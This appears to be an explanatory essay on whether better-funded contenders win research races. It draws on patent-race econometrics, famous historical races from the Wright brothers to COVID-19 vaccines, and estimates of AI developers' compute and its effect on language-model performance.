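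Neil Thompson describes another method in IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020). The patent office initially keeps applications secret, so two companies can file for the same invention without knowing about each other. Thompson and Kuhn (2017) conclude in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* that patent races are common, particularly in information technology. But the prize is usually smaller than in the models. In slides on the same work, Thompson and Kuhn (2019) note that both firms typically get a patent, so the winner "takes more" rather than taking all.

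Patent disputes and near-simultaneous filings only show the losing firms that almost finished. A firm that ran out of money halfway doesn't appear in these records, so studies that rely on them probably understate how much funding matters.

### Cash and drug patents

Schroth and Szalay (2010), in *Cash Breeds Success*, used citations to reconstruct races for drug and biotechnology patents. They grouped the patents that a firm filed in the same week, because drug companies often file related patents together, and treated each group as the prize in one race. This turned 77,704 corporate patents into 37,283 groups. Financial data were available only for companies with shares traded in the United States, and these companies won 8,399 of the groups.

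For each race, Schroth and Szalay selected 14 contenders. Four were incumbents, the firms that owned the most valuable patents cited by the winning patent. The other ten were newcomers, which could be large, established companies that owned none of the cited patents. They chose the newcomers with the best predicted chances, based on their finances and patent records, and always included the actual winner.

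They then fitted a multinomial logit, a statistical model that gives each contender a probability of winning and makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Because they used the logarithm of cash, the result is Tullock's formula with cash in place of research spending:

Chance that i wins = (cashᵢ^β × otherᵢ) / (the sum of the same product for all 14 firms)

Here "other" combines the firm's remaining characteristics, such as its patent record, and β is the power to which cash is raised. The table gives β for the quarter of patent groups with the most citations. In the last column, the model also accounts for each firm's total assets.

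| Period | β | β, accounting for total assets | Chance of beating an equal rival with half the cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 53% |
| 1980–84 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 57% |
| 1985–89 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 56% |
| 1990–94 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 53% |
| 1995–99 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 61% |

In 1995–99, the average contender for one of these patents had an 8% chance of winning in a field of 14. According to Schroth and Szalay, having one standard deviation more cash, a large increase from an average of about $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion, raised that chance by 4.7 percentage points, or almost 60%. A one-standard-deviation increase in total assets, which make borrowing easier, roughly doubled a firm's chance.

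A firm's chance of winning depends just as much on its rivals' cash. If all 13 rivals had increased their cash by the same factor while one firm's stayed constant, that firm's chance would have fallen from 8% to about 4%. The model assumes that exactly one contender wins, so anything that helps one firm must hurt the others. The result therefore doesn't show that firms monitor each other's cash.

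For the least-cited patents, the effect of cash was weaker in most periods, and in the late 1970s it was negative. Schroth and Szalay suspect that firms did not race for many of these patents. Their method also probably understates the effect of cash, because firms with little past success appear in the data when they win but seldom when they lose.

A firm's record of earlier patents in the field raised its chance in every period. Incumbency had a less consistent effect. Where valuable patents less than a year old had a clear effect, they made their owner less likely to win the next race, perhaps because a new drug would have competed with the owner's existing one. Among the most-cited groups, patents between one and three years old usually helped. In an earlier version of the paper, Schroth and Szalay (2007) found almost the reverse. Patents under two years old helped incumbents, and those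 over three years old hurt them.

The 2007 version also estimated the effect of cash separately for incumbents and newcomers. Incumbents near the top of the range of cash as a share of assets were 45 to 54 percentage points more likely to win than those near the bottom. For newcomers, the difference was 29 to 40 points. These figures are less trustworthy than the later ones because the economists had to guess how much cash many losers had. When an incumbent won, for example, they assumed that the losing newcomer had its industry's average ratio of cash to assets. When they measured cash in dollars rather than as a share of assets, more cash appeared to make newcomers less likely to win.

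### Does money bring success, or success bring money?

A company with a promising compound can raise money easily, so its cash may be a sign of coming success rather than a cause of it. Schroth and Szalay tried to remove this effect by using only the part of each firm's cash that they could predict from its finances two and three years earlier and from its rivals' characteristics.

For the most-cited patents, the correction lowered β from 0.83 to 0.63 in 1995–99 and from 0.56 to 0.17 in 1990–94. The correction may still be too small, because drug research is slow. A compound patented today could already have been attracting investors three years ago.

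Winning also affects what a firm does next. Thompson and Kuhn compared firms that filed just before a rival with firms that filed just after one. In a race this close, the order of filing is largely luck, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to who won. According to MIT Sloan, winners did 14% more follow-on research, and losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention. A study that measured budgets after the race could therefore find that winners spend more even if money had no influence on who won.

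*Beyond the finish line*, a study of simultaneous patent applications by leading technology firms, finds that losers go on to innovate more than winners. The effect is stronger when shareholders have short horizons and the chief executive has little protection from them. This result and the finding that winning encourages research could both be right, since a company that drops one invention may work harder on others.

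The same problem affects the next race. Suppose laboratories A and B each spend $100 million a year and A wins a patent by luck. If A then spends 14% more on the same line of research, it enters the next race with the larger budget. Over many races, the bigger spender will often be the firm that won before, and its budget will reflect its skill and luck as well as its funding. Schroth and Szalay partly correct for this by accounting for each firm's past patents, although patent counts measure skill imperfectly.

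A better test would use money that arrived for reasons unrelated to any firm's research. *Developing Novel Drugs* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2017) uses the expansion of Medicare's prescription coverage this way, but it studies how novel the drugs are rather than who finishes first. If the drug companies that gained most from the expansion also began to win more races against those that gained least, that would be much stronger evidence that the money caused the wins.

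### From cash to the returns exponent

The returns exponent, λ, relates success to research spending. The exponent β relates it to cash, which a firm can also save or spend on marketing. But Schroth and Szalay separately estimated how research spending rises with cash, and the two results together give a rough value of λ. For the most-cited patents in 1990–94, research spending rose as cash to the power 0.429, and the chance of winning relative to a rival's rose as cash to the power 0.172. If cash helps only by paying for research, then

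λ = 0.172 / 0.429 = 0.40

The same calculation for 1995–99 gives 0.634 / 1.333, or 0.48. A contender that spends twice as much as its rival would then win 57% or 58% of the time, close to the 59% that the square root gives.

The result is unstable. For the next most-cited quarter of patents, λ is 2.7 in 1990–94 and 1.1 in 1995–99, which would give the bigger spender an 87% chance of winning in the first period and a 68% chance in the second. The research figures cover each company's whole budget, most of which went to other projects. Cash may also help in ways unrelated to research, such as paying for patent lawyers. These estimates vary too much to show whether λ is above or below 1.

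A more direct method is to compare firms' research budgets with the number of patents they obtain each year. If each patent represents one discovery, this number estimates the arrival rate. Even then, the answer depends on whether we compare different firms or follow one firm over time.

Suppose A spends $200 million a year and obtains 20 patents, while B spends $100 million and obtains ten. Twice the money goes with twice the patents, so λ appears to be 1. A then raises its budget by 21%, to $242 million, and obtains 22 patents, an increase of 10%. Within this one firm,

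λ = ln(1.10) / ln(1.21) = 0.5

Comparing different firms may give a higher estimate of the effect of funding than comparing the same firm over time, because a better-funded firm may also have better scientists, whose record helped it obtain the larger budget. The estimate within a firm may be too low because new staff need several years to produce results. Accounting changes can also alter reported spending without affecting the research, which would make money look less effective within a firm than it is.

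The right estimate depends on the forecaster's question. Someone who knows only the two original budgets should use the comparison between firms, which gives A a 67% chance, because A's larger budget is also a sign of its better scientists. If B then unexpectedly receives a grant that doubles its budget to $200 million, and A's doesn't change, the forecaster should use the within-firm λ of 0.5 for the increase, because the grant doesn't give B better scientists. B's output rises from ten patents a year to about 14, so A still has a 59% chance even though the budgets are now equal.

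### Do drug companies really race?

In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson examined internal data on individual research programmes at ten large drug companies. After accounting for outside events that affected every firm, they found only a weak correlation between the firms' spending. If rivals responded to each other's spending, we might expect their budgets to rise and fall together.

Cockburn and Henderson also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals were getting good results. In a pure winner-take-all race, a rival's discovery leaves less to find. They interpret their result as evidence of large spillovers.

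Schroth and Szalay later studied a larger group of firms and found that their research spending moved together more closely. For some groups of patents, factors shared by all the contenders in a race explained up to 47% of the variation in spending that the model could account for. But Schroth and Szalay had deliberately selected firms with a record of success in the same line of research, so new science could have led all of them to spend more without any of them reacting to a rival.

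Firms may be responding to their rivals' budgets even if those budgets are only weakly correlated. In Tullock's contest, a firm's best budget rises with its rival's at first and then falls, so the correlation across many races could be close to zero. Cockburn and Henderson caution that theory allows many patterns, but they doubt the more extreme models, in which rivals waste most of the prize's value by racing for it.

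The evidence of racing is clearer in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Researchers can use the archive to identify teams that were working on the same discovery. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) finds that the losing team's paper still gets cited, but 21% less than the winning team's.

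Even this partial prize seems to affect how scientists work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) finds that proteins with more scientific potential attract more competitors, and that scientists finish these proteins' structures faster but at lower quality. The pattern is weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, which suggests that competition is at least part of the cause. This supports the prediction that contenders hurry more when being first is worth more.

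### Leaders and followers

Harris and Vickers's 1987 model predicts that the contender in front will work harder than the one behind. Lerner tested this in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), using data on disk drive manufacturers from 1971 to 1988. Disk drives suited the test because anyone could measure how much data each manufacturer's products stored in a given area. Contrary to the model, firms that trailed the leader were more likely to improve their drives, even after Lerner accounted for differences in financing and technological opportunity. The effect was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when there were many new entrants.

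Firms that improve more often do not necessarily win. A manufacturer that goes from 60% of the leader's storage density to 80% has made rapid progress, but it is still behind. It may have found the improvement easier because it could study the leader's product. Lerner's result is therefore stronger evidence that followers keep trying than that they overtake the leader.

Leaders may hold back because a new product would take sales from their old one. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) models competition between disk drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to measure this effect. Established firms could innovate much more cheaply than new entrants and had good reason to move first, yet they were slower. The threat to their existing sales explained at least 51% of the delay. A forecaster who looked only at resources would have overestimated the established firms' speed.

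Who wins also depends on the age of the technology. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tests a racing model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Small firms bring their own innovations to market when they pioneer a new generation of drives or improve a recent one, but license them to others once a generation is mature. Leaders of mature generations tend to stay ahead. A large company's lead therefore predicts who will make the next improvement better than it predicts who will replace the technology.

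Laboratory experiments avoid several problems with industry data, since the experimenters can observe every loser and decide who starts ahead. Experiments cannot estimate λ for real research, because the experimenters set the rule that turns effort into progress. But they can show how people respond to being ahead or behind. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, trailing players put in less effort, as Harris and Vickers predicted but contrary to what Lerner's results would suggest.

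One possible reason for the difference is that the players had no existing product to protect. The leader in the experiment had nothing to lose by finishing first, whereas a disk drive manufacturer that finished first might lose sales of its current model. An experiment could test this explanation by paying the leader a regular income that stopped when anyone won.

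## Did the better-funded side win the best-known races of the past?

By the end of 1903, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had spent tens of thousands of dollars trying to build the first aeroplane. Wilbur and Orville Wright had spent less than $1,000, and they flew first. There are too few famous races like this one to estimate the returns exponent, λ. But historians know far more about these races, including why the losers lost, than economists know about most patent races.

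### The first aeroplane

Langley had already flown small powered models without a pilot. The War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a full-size machine, Smithsonian Magazine reports. His funding totaled $73,000, including money he borrowed from Smithsonian funds, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. The Wrights paid for their work with profits from their bicycle shop and had no outside backers, according to East (1961) in *Wright Brothers National Memorial, North Carolina*. They spent under $1,000, according to Financial History (2017).

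Langley launched his machine from a houseboat on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, and it fell into the water both times. On 17 December, Orville Wright flew for 12 seconds, and Wilbur later flew for 59 seconds. No European aeroplane flew for that long until 1907, according to the National Park Service's *Wright Brothers*.

Langley had scaled up a design that worked as a model. But a machine twice as long needs about eight times the power, and a structure strong enough at one size may collapse at a larger one. He also relied on engine power and a naturally stable shape, whereas the Wrights concentrated on steering. When their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they expected from published data, they built a wind tunnel to take their own measurements. They made about 1,000 glides in 1902. Their engine was weaker than Langley's, but their propellers got about a third more useful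 work from the same power.

Langley outspent the Wrights 73 to one, so Tullock's formula gives him a 99% chance of winning if λ is 1 and 90% if λ is 0.5. But this ratio overstates his advantage, because his budget included wages and the Wrights' did not. Langley paid his ten machinists and carpenters $800 a month, or $80 each. If we assume that each brother worked half-time for four and a half years at that wage, their labour was worth about $4,300, and Langley's advantage shrinks to 14 to one. With λ at 0.5, the formula then gives him a 79% chance, so the Wrights' win is weak evidence against it.

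The inventor Hiram Maxim also gave up after spending $100,000, and Clément Ader's machine, which the French government paid for, failed. East explains that none of the early experimenters knew enough about aerodynamics to design a machine capable of controlled flight. More money for the same designs would probably not have helped.

### The atomic bomb

The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, while Germany budgeted 8 million reichsmarks for its nuclear research. DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* puts the two sums at $24 billion and $24 million in today's money, a ratio of a thousand to one. When the United States used the bomb in August 1945, Germany had not yet built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

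The historian Mark Walker argues in *Nazis and the Bomb* that Germany lost because its leaders "did not really try". In the winter of 1941–42, the army asked its scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not be ready soon. The army therefore kept the research at laboratory scale. Germany's tiny nuclear budget was a choice, because the country spent about as much on rockets as the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project.

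After the war, the British held ten German scientists in a country house and secretly recorded them. Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist, said that in 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker doubted that full support would have been enough, because Allied bombers would have destroyed the factories. Some of the scientists also said they had not wanted to succeed, but this was a convenient claim after losing, and others in the house disputed it.

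The Americans did not know how little Germany was doing. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker writes that it is hard to imagine the United States spending so much without credible reports of a German project. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a country to spend huge sums even when the rival is hardly competing.

The Soviet Union began its crash programme after Hiroshima, too late to come first, and tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans. Its spending is hard to express in dollars, partly because the programme used prison labour. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes a secret system of labour camps created for the project.

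### How American analysts misjudged the Soviet bomb

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes American projections of the first Soviet bomb as having become "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946, analysts first estimated that the bomb would come some time between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. The CIA's July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 most probable. Analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

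Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that the CIA's director later argued that the forecast of the test was wrong by only a "few months". His defence relies on the earliest possible date in the forecast, which was about ten months too late, rather than the most probable date, which was nearly four years too late.

The analysts could not follow the research directly because of Soviet secrecy, so they estimated progress from inputs, mainly uranium. The United States had access to ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. The Americans and British had also taken control of foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts believed these shortages would slow the programme.

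The analysts then applied the American timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had, at most, a small reactor like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to reach their first test, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit".

Steury criticises this use of American experience. The Soviets had spies, German scientists, published American information and the certainty that a bomb could work. But the timetable was fairly accurate. The Nuclear Museum dates the first Soviet reactor to 25 December 1946, and adding 31 months gives late July 1949, about a month before the test. One match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the analysts' larger mistake was starting the 31 months too late and then assuming further delays.

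The analysts also had evidence that their uranium figures were wrong. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make as much as 60 tons of it a month. The analysts calculated that the Soviets might be building two large reactors, but concluded that the known uranium reserves could not supply them. The reserve figures came from pre-war surveys, and the Soviets had since begun mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts didn't know about.

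In 1948 the analysts accepted that Soviet reserves were larger than they had thought. They raised their estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could eventually build, but did not change their estimated date for the first one. A forecaster who relies on figures for a rival's inputs should ask how the forecast would change if those figures were badly wrong. The calcium evidence was a good reason for the analysts to give a much wider range of dates.

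### Choosing a race to the Moon

In April 1961, eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961) for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who directed NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, replied nine days later in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), where he rated America's chances of beating the Soviets to four goals.

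| Goal | American chance, according to von Braun | His dates | Who did it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed laboratory in orbit | not "a good chance" | Soviets possibly in 1961, Americans in 1964 | Soviet Union, 1971 |
| Soft landing of a radio transmitter on the Moon | "sporting chance" | Soviets at any time, Americans in early 1962 | Soviet Union, February 1966 |
| Crew around the Moon | "sporting chance" | Americans in 1965–66, one Soviet possibly in 1962–63 | United States, December 1968 |
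| Crew landing on the Moon and returning | "excellent chance" | Americans in 1967–68 | United States, July 1969 |

Von Braun calculated that the rocket which had just launched a Soviet probe towards Venus could put 14,000 pounds into orbit, while America's one-man capsule weighed 3,900. That was enough to launch several astronauts at once or to land instruments on the Moon. But bringing a person back from the Moon's surface would take a rocket about ten times as powerful. The United States did not have one, and he thought it unlikely that the Soviets did.

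He had therefore picked the goal for which the Soviet head start mattered least, just as laboratory B's head start matters less in a longer race. Von Braun also considered that the Soviets could avoid the problem by refueling smaller rockets in orbit, but he expected this to take several years and to be visible from the United States.

His two firmest judgements about the winner were correct, but his dates were too early. The Americans landed a year or two later than he had predicted, and nobody put a laboratory into orbit for another ten years. The two "sporting" chances are harder to assess because the phrase is so vague that almost any result would fit it. The United States won one and lost the other.

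His forecast for the landing also depended on an "all-out crash program", which he expected to cost well over $1 billion extra in the first year and perhaps twice as much in later years. He wanted money for a second shift of workers but expected diminishing returns beyond that, advising against a third shift because tired people make mistakes in research. A week earlier, NASA had estimated that landing by 1967 would cost about $33 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. That was $10 billion more than the agency's entire projected budget for the next decade.

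Von Braun had an interest in the answer, since his centre was developing the large rockets. But NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, judged the easier goals similarly in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*. He saw "no chance" of being first with a laboratory for several people and "a chance" of being first to send a crew around the Moon.

The American victory is weak evidence of how much money helps in other races, since the United States chose this goal partly because it had a good chance of getting there first. A contender that can choose its races will win more often than we would expect from its budget alone.

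### The human genome

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA. By 2000 it had cost more than $3 billion worldwide, according to the Human Genome Project Information Archive. According to Macmillan's *Why is knowing the sequence of the human genome important?*, a private company, Celera, planned to do the job in three years for $300 million. Celera broke the whole genome into fragments, read them and used computers to put them back in order. Most geneticists had considered this too difficult because human DNA contains so many repeated passages.

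Celera's computers finished their first assembly on 23 June 2000, according to Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*. Three days later, the two sides jointly announced that each had a working draft. The White House had pressed them to settle their differences before the presidential election, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, so the tie was partly a political agreement.

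The ten-to-one difference in spending also exaggerates Celera's advantage in efficiency. The $3 billion covers a decade of work at many institutions, while the $300 million was Celera's planned budget for three years. Celera started later, with better machines, and could use the data that the public project published. Its leader, Craig Venter, showed that a cheaper method could work, but he did not repeat the whole public project for a tenth of the price.

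The competition also sped up the public project, because its leaders worried that Congress might stop funding them and that Celera would patent its data. A forecaster using the project's earlier pace would have expected Celera to win by a wide margin.

### The first COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed supported several vaccine developers at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2020) separates development funding from contracts to buy doses. The table is current as of 22 December 2020.

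| Developer | Development | Purchases | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | none | $1.9 billion | authorised 11 December |
| Moderna | $955 million | $3.1 billion | authorised 18 December |
| Johnson & Johnson | $456 million | $1 billion | late trials |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford | none | $1.2 billion | late trials |
| Novavax | none | $1.6 billion | late trials |
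| Sanofi and GSK | $31 million | $2.04 billion | early trials |
| Merck and IAVI | $38 million | none | early trials |

Pfizer won by a week. If we put only the development money from the American contracts into Tullock's formula with λ = 1, Pfizer has no chance of being first and Moderna has a 65% chance. But Pfizer also had its own money, and its partner BioNTech received €375 million from the German government, according to *Operation Warp Speed*. The American contracts were therefore only part of each developer's budget.

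Purchase contracts cause a different problem because they aren't research spending, although a promise to buy doses makes winning more valuable and can let a company build factories before its trials end. The government also buys more from developers that succeed. In December 2020, Pfizer ranked third in total contract value. By 1 March 2021, government purchases from Pfizer had grown to $5.97 billion, and the Congressional Research Service's 2021 update puts it slightly ahead of Moderna. Someone using the later figures could conclude that the best-funded developer had won, when much of the money came after it won.

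The two leaders used the same new technology, messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. Their near tie fits this shared technology better than it fits the difference in their contracts. Who came first also depends on how the milestone is defined, since Russia had registered its own vaccine in August 2020, before running large-scale trials.

### Why these races don't give a success rate

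| Race | Spending | First | Margin | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Langley $73,000, Wrights under $1,000 | Wrights | Langley never flew his machine | Better control and measurements |
| Atomic bomb | US $2 billion, Germany 8 million reichsmarks, no comparable Soviet figure | United States | Four years over the Soviet Union, Germany never finished | Industrial-scale effort |
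| Crewed Moon landing | US forecast of $33 billion, no comparable Soviet figure | United States | No Soviet crew ever landed | Both sides needed a new rocket, and the US committed to building one |
| Draft human genome | Public project over $3 billion, Celera planned $300 million | Declared tie | None | Celera's faster method against an earlier start |
| COVID-19 vaccine in the US | Warp Speed contracts of $1.9 billion for Pfizer and $4.1 billion for Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech | One week | Same technology, with other funding for Pfizer and BioNTech |

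The better-funded side clearly won the race to build the atomic bomb but lost the race to achieve powered flight. The Americans, who reached the Moon first, probably outspent the Soviets, but Soviet secrecy makes that hard to prove. The genome race was a tie, and the vaccine result depends on which funding we count. The better-funded side therefore won between one and three of the five races. Even three clear wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

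These races are also a biased sample, because upsets are more likely to become famous. People remember the Wrights partly because two bicycle makers beat a government-funded scientist. Suppose the better-funded side wins 80 races out of 100, and popular histories cover half of the upsets but only a tenth of the expected wins. Readers will then hear about ten upsets and eight expected wins, and may conclude that money is a slight disadvantage. Studies of patents reduce this problem by including thousands of races that never became famous.

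Dramatic retellings can also make an event look like a race when it was hardly one. After Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project's public relations staff played up the "race with the Germans", according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015). If we count Germany as a serious contender, we credit funding with beating a rival that was hardly competing. Forecasters who use the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing as precedents for a government AI project also risk overlooking similar projects that failed quietly.

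### When money was necessary

Individual cases are more useful for understanding why spending mattered. A bomb required industrial plants to separate uranium or produce plutonium, so Germany could not have won on its laboratory budget, however good its physicists were. The Moon landing required a rocket far larger than any that existed. In such races, a contender has almost no chance until it can pay for a serious attempt, so a forecaster should check which contenders can afford one and intend to make it.

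An attempt at flight was much cheaper. The Wrights could pay for gliders and a wind tunnel from the profits of their bicycle shop, and they learned something from each failure. Langley spent his extra money on a larger machine and a stronger engine, which didn't fix the design. His budget was more than seventy times what the Wrights spent on materials and travel, so he could have used some of it to test other designs.

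Operation Warp Speed instead spread its money across seven candidates based on three technologies, in case some failed. Merck abandoned its vaccine in January 2021, and Sanofi's was still in early trials that March, but three others had received authorisation by then. The government didn't need to know which developer would be first. An investor who had to choose one company in the spring of 2020 would have, and the size of the development grants would have pointed to Moderna.

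## Does investment explain which AI developer leads?

At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity. OpenAI owned very little, but it probably had slightly more capacity for its own work than Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models. This is because OpenAI rents its chips from cloud companies, while Google uses most of its chips for things other than DeepMind's work. Whether the best-resourced developer leads therefore depends on which resources we count.

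### From owning chips to training a model

Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini for corporate customers. DeepMind shares the rest with other systems, such as content recommendation. Epoch AI later estimated that DeepMind used 1.58 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, just under a third of what Google owned. That estimate includes the chips that run DeepMind's models for customers.

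Similarly, Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, but in mid-2025 it used about half of its capacity to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

A developer also uses much more computing capacity than goes into any one model. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, so about 870,000 of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents went to research. In 2024, less than a tenth of its research compute spending went to final training runs. If that share held in 2025, final training runs used the equivalent of about 84,000 H100s, or 5% of OpenAI's total compute.

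OpenAI could double the compute for its final training runs without buying any chips, by moving a tenth of the capacity that serves customers to training. Even an exact figure for a developer's total compute is therefore a poor guide to the size of its next model.

| Developer | Owned by the company, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Used for its AI, December 2025 (90% range) | Spending on compute |
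|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | $16 billion in 2025, $50 billion planned for 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 million, all of Google | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | no separate figure |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | $6.8 billion in 2025, nearly $10 billion in July–September 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 million, all of Meta | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | no separate figure |
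| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million in its two main data centres | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | no separate figure |
| Z.ai | no figure | no figure | $216 million for research, July 2024 to June 2025 |
| MiniMax | no figure | no figure | $141 million for research, October 2024 to September 2025 |

Epoch AI's estimates of use cover only the five American developers, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are missing from the table. Its spending figures for Z.ai and MiniMax leave out the cost of serving customers, so they are not directly comparable with the totals above them.

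Some of the biggest investors in AI hardware are not contenders for the lead in AI development. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud and data-centre companies will make $770 billion in capital investments this year. Ranking developers by capital investment would put Amazon and Microsoft far ahead of Anthropic, which rents compute from Amazon and Google.

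### How large is OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic?

Estimates of OpenAI's compute relative to Anthropic's range from about 1.25 to 2.4 times, even though the data are best for these two developers. OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic on compute in 2025, but by December it was using only about 1.5 times as much compute. Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply late in the year, which would raise its year-end capacity much more than its annual total.

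OpenAI's advantage then probably shrank. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure as $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion in 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter, about 1.25 times Anthropic's latest figure. In a race between only these two companies with λ = 1, Tullock's formula would give OpenAI a 70% chance of winning based on annual spending in 2025, 59% based on capacity in December 2025, and 56% based on the 2026 quarterly figures.

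The companies also account differently for models that cloud providers run on their behalf. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for this capacity, while until 2026 OpenAI took a share of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, which leaves this capacity out of OpenAI's total for that period. Including it would raise the total by perhaps 25%. For forecasting a race, it might be better to exclude this capacity for both companies, since a developer may be unable to move those chips to research.

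A single contract can also change the ratios. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. The site contains about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI was using in December 2025. If that capacity moved to Anthropic and nothing else changed, Anthropic would go from having 1.9 times as much computing power as xAI to 4.7 times as much. But xAI is also building, and it plans to expand its second site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

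Some of these estimates are too uncertain to rank the developers. OpenAI's median is 10% above DeepMind's, but the ranges overlap widely, and there is nearly a 40% chance that DeepMind had more if the two errors are independent and roughly log-normal (meaning that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve). The figures for Anthropic come partly from an internal memo at its rival OpenAI, which put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9.

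### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from methods that its developer keeps to itself. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. To estimate training compute, they multiplied the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. They then fitted this equation:

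Log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of the score divided by the shortfall from 100%. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 69%. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole industry. The developer effect captures how well a company's models perform on average for their compute, and the model effect is whatever remains.

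Any of these effects can be expressed as extra compute. Microsoft's developer effect is 1.41, and dividing it by 0.79 gives about 1.8, so its models did as well as a small developer's models with about 60 (10^1.8) times the compute. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was equivalent to only 2.3 times the compute. Between the first and last periods, each about a year long, the effect of methods shared across the industry was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

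Across all 809 models, differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in performance, the developer explained 14%, and shared progress explained about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to the individual model. In their main finding, Mertens and colleagues put the developer's contribution at 14–18%, although it reaches 34% in some smaller samples. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute explained 45% of the variation.

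The result is different for the best models. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored highest in the first period, with 30%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored highest in the last, with 85% and about 5,000 times the compute. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which the paper rounds to 80–90%.

The breakdown of the improvement is even more lopsided, as extra compute could account for all of it. The log-odds rose by 2.5 in total. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less well by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B did by Meta's.

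The 5,000-fold increase relies on an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took estimates for such models from the website LifeArchitect.ai, then repeated the analysis without those models. In that analysis, the last top model is DeepSeek V3, and compute increases about 80-fold. Compute is still the largest contributor, at 1.5, but shared progress contributes almost half as much.

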